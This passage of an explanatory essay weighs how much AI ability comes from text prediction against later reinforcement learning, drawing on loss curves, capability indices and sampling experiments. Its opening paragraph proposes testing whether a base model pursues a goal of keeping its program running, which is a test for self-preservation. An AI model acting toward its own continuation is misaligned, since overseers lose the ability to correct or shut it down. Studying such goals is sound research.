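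If Andreas, janus and Shanahan are right about base models, roses should be equally common under both notes, and any goals in the text should change when the character does. If the self-predictor account is right, the notes should matter mainly when the text suggests that the model is writing as itself, and the effect should depend on how the text describes the model. If the model has a goal of its own, roses should be more common whenever they keep the program running, in diaries and tax instructions alike, regardless of the character or how the text describes the model. The researchers would also have to check that the model still wrote like a gardener in other respects. Otherwise, it might still be role-playing, having taken the note as the opening of a story about a computer that tries to stay switched on.

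None of the experiments on base models described here tested for a goal that carries over from one writer to another. They found preparation for later tokens, a little planning, and representations of what writers are trying to convey. Testing only a chatbot wouldn't show whether base models have such a goal, because developers train chatbots to keep one character's aims from one conversation to the next.

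## How much of today's AI ability comes from prediction alone?

Any ability in a finished chatbot could come from pretraining or from later training. One way to separate the two sources is to compare how well a company's base models predict text with how well its finished models perform. Outsiders couldn't do this for the leading models until late 2026, because the companies kept their prediction losses secret. OpenAI published its figures on 22 November and Anthropic on 4 December.

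### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki argues that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. As evidence, he cites the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which the models had not trained on. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, gives 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026), and 0.732 for an unreleased model.

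These differences in loss compound over successive tokens. The loss is in nats per token, so a fall of 0.143 between GPT-4o and Astra means that Astra typically assigns about 15 per cent more probability to the true next token. Over 100 tokens, Astra assigns the true passage about 1.6 million times as much probability as GPT-4o does.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Much of the early decline came from a single step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's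 progress in between came almost entirely from training done after pretraining.

Pachocki connects the recent fall in loss to new abilities. He says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027. However, the loss alone doesn't show which abilities will appear there. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) had already warned that a model with a lower loss may have abilities that nobody could have extrapolated from weaker models.

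The curve has some technical weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison between those two models. The sample contains only code, so adding more code to the training text would have lowered the loss even if the models had become no better at predicting novels or medical notes.

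The figures also do not show how close the models are to perfect prediction. The step from GPT-4o to Astra would have removed almost half of the remaining error if the entropy of the code were 0.6 nats per token, but less than a quarter if it were 0.3.

### Compression and test scores before reasoning models

Good evidence already linked better prediction with greater ability before these figures came out. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how many bits per character 31 publicly available models from many organisations needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They compared this with the models' average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematical reasoning.

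The relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of around −0.95 in each area, so differences in compression accounted for roughly 90 per cent of the variation in scores. It held for models with different designs, sizes and training data. Compression was measured in bits per character because models divide text into tokens differently, and every model could use the same amount of earlier text.

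However, Huang and colleagues tested mainly base models, partly because of a common belief that a model acquires its intelligence during pretraining and that later training adds little. That belief was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, whose later training mostly taught them to follow requests and be polite. It soon became hard to defend after OpenAI released o1 a few months later, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

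A correlation across models also can't show that prediction causes the ability. Companies that spend more on training tend to get both a lower loss and higher scores, and a company might add textbooks that improve its model's test scores much more than its average loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of data by training small models with combinations of training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. They compared test scores because losses on one fixed sample are hard to compare between models trained on different text. They caution that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything.

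### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that the loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it to set a speed limit on AI development. To support his objection, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index.

That index is a modified version of one by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It uses item response theory, which estimates how difficult each test is and how able each model is from the results of many models on many tests. Examiners can use the same method to compare pupils who sat different exams. According to the notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

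| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 by Anthropic's measure, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that the loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most.

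These comparisons show that a base model's loss doesn't determine how capable the finished system will be. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. That is plausible, but the models differ in other ways. OpenAI may have changed the examples it used in later training, and o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use much more computation on each question. Equal losses suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had similar base models, but don't prove that they shared one.

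Prediction still seems to have mattered. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 reasons at length before answering, but GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. It was also newer, though, and OpenAI may have improved its later training. Astra has a much lower loss and a much higher score than o3, but it also had more advanced reinforcement learning, so the gain could come from either.

Each company measured loss with its own test data and units, so only the shapes of the loss curves can be compared. Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best internal model, but this doesn't mean that Claude 1 predicted text better than Astra. Comparing the index scores also requires care, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in the settings available to the public.

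Even within one company, the size of a fall in loss doesn't determine the gain in ability. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the best internal model, the loss fell six times as much, but the score rose by only 6.9 points.

Nobody can turn these figures into a percentage of ability that comes from prediction. The index has no natural zero, so 149 isn't 17 per cent more ability than 127. The two kinds of training also depend on each other, so their contributions can't be split into separate shares. A base model often fails a test because it continues the text instead of answering the question, and reinforcement learning would achieve very little with a network that hadn't been trained on language.

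### When progress sped up

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The text-prediction loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat for most of this period, so better prediction can't easily explain OpenAI's share of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning programs for unusual problems, which recent reinforcement learning had not targeted.

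In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist noted that the pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic's speedup may simply be due to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which arrived later there than at OpenAI.

Anthropic's losses complicate that explanation. They stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, but had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026 and kept falling, so Anthropic's faster progress coincided with better prediction. OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 is therefore clearer evidence for the role of reinforcement learning. METR also pointed out that when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, the improvement in its models' scores didn't speed up as much.

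Kaplan adds that the loss would become less informative if companies had to keep it above some limit. They could raise the loss with almost no downside, for example by changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declines at the end of pretraining. They could also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Developers already blur the line between the stages in the other direction by training base models partly on text written by earlier models. A base model that predicts a reasoning model's worked solutions can pick up methods that the reasoning model learned by reinforcement.

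### Success over many attempts

If a base model can already solve a problem once in fifty attempts, reinforcement learning may only make it do so more reliably. Researchers test this by giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a test has two problems:

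| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 2% | 2% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B. The base model can solve both problems.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found this pattern in real models, across tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points after 128 attempts. They also gave the base and trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model up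 to 1,024 attempts at each of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Both versions solved 19 problems, and the base model solved another 4. The trained version solved no problems that the base model missed.

Guessing is a serious concern here because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked some of the reasoning by hand and usually found at least one sound solution, even to hard problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes the tests. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt at an AIME problem only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that measure, however, a trained 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead over the base model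 at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model to predict a stronger model's written reasoning token by token, extended what models could solve. In these experiments, next-token prediction on better text added abilities that reinforcement learning did not, although the stronger model had acquired some of its own skill through reinforcement learning.

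### Better answers without further training

Aayush Karan and Yilun Du of Harvard showed in 2025 that a base model can reason much better if a program samples from its predictions in a different way. Their method favours answers to which the model assigns a high probability as a whole, whereas lowering the temperature favours the most probable next token at each step.

Suppose a model starts a solution with step A 40 per cent of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with step B the other 60 per cent of the time and then continues in one of six equally likely ways, so each complete solution through B has a probability of 10 per cent. Karan and Du raised the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power. That gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the solution through A and 6 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0006 for all the solutions through B combined, so the program would choose A about 98 per cent of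 the time. If it raised only the probabilities of the first step to the fourth power, it would choose B 84 per cent of the time.

Nobody can list every possible answer to a real problem, so the program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the versions that the model finds more probable. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, were:

| | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
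|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Base model, lower temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The method came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, without any reward or any change to the parameters. Karan and Du estimate that it needed about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Much of what reinforcement learning seemed to add to this model was therefore already there after training on prediction. But Alibaba had pretrained the model partly on mathematics problems and solutions written by an earlier chatbot, which had gone through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model could learn from human writing alone.

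### New abilities after longer training

Reinforcement learning of the usual kind can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. If every attempt at a problem fails and every failure scores zero, there is no success to reinforce. But small improvements can add up, allowing the model to complete tasks the base model never would. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the task is less than one in 10³⁰, too low to succeed in any feasible number of attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate to 99 per cent per step, the chance of completing the whole task rises to 37 per cent. One can describe this large practical change either as drawing out abilities the model already had or as adding a new one.

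Several experiments since then have found such gains. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. Its success on the first attempt rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. It also learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. On some mathematics tests where the original model was already strong, success over many attempts stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The original model had already been trained on the reasoning of a stronger one, so the project measured what longer training adds to such a model, not a base model.

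Yiyou Sun and colleagues chose families of programming problems that their model could not solve even with many attempts. Since no program earned the full reward, they first rewarded programs for passing some of the tests, and later only for passing all of them. After a long period of almost no success, the model's performance on some families rose abruptly to nearly perfect.

It's hard to tell whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities, because nobody knows exactly what most models learned in pretraining. Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem in late 2025 by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. During pretraining, the models saw problems that took up to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised the share of problems the models could solve within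 128 attempts by up to 42 percentage points. Neither practice on problems they had already mastered nor practice on problems that were far too hard for them produced such a gain. For stories in a different setting, reinforcement learning worked only if the setting had appeared in pretraining, but about 1 per cent of the pretraining text was enough.

This experiment reconciles much of the earlier disagreement. Reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do when the model has learned the component skills from prediction and the new task is only slightly too hard for it. When the model already solves a problem occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable. The 2025 experiments used far less reinforcement learning than companies use now. Anthropic runs thousands of environments in which models practise tasks, according to 机器之心. Finding no new abilities in a small model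 after a short training run is therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning adds none to Claude or GPT-6.2.

### What a person would say and what will happen

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks predicting text is the wrong place to start. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. In his view, imitating people who have a model of the world doesn't give a system one. He also argued that next-token prediction isn't a real goal, because the predictions don't influence the tokens. Without a goal, he said, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so the system has no standard by which to correct itself from later experience. He wants systems that act, observe the results and keep learning from them for as long as they run.

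Sutton's contrast between people and events doesn't hold for all text. The tissue report at the end of a surgeon's note depends on the patient's disease, and the result of an experiment depends on nature, so a network that predicts these tokens is scored on what happened. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network learned the effects of interventions from this kind of record. But OpenAI's published losses are poor evidence against Sutton, because they measure how well a model predicts code that somebody chose to write. The loss on a record of what programs printed when they ran would be a better test. The taxi and orbit networks also partly support him, since they predicted their data very well but failed when the questions changed.

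Prediction can be a useful starting point for learning from rewards, even though Sutton is right that pretraining gives a network no reward for influencing events. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An untrained network would produce that answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so in practice it would never receive a reward. The base models in these experiments often succeeded within a hundred attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. Checking whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests also provides the standard of right and wrong that Sutton thought was missing, although pretraining didn't use it.

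The gains from GPT-4o to o3 at nearly the same loss fit his view that systems need to learn from the results of their actions. The chess network Leela surpassed every human player this way because a computer can play millions of games and score each one exactly. A computer can also generate many proofs and programs and score them exactly, but doing the same for attempts to run a company or treat a patient is much harder.

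Sutton also demands lifelong learning. He said that a language model isn't surprised by unexpected events and doesn't change because of them. This is wrong within a single text, since a model's predictions change after the text reports that an experiment failed, and Chinchilla used the results of its own experiments to choose the right object. But a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed, so the next conversation starts without the result unless somebody saves it and includes it in the model's input.
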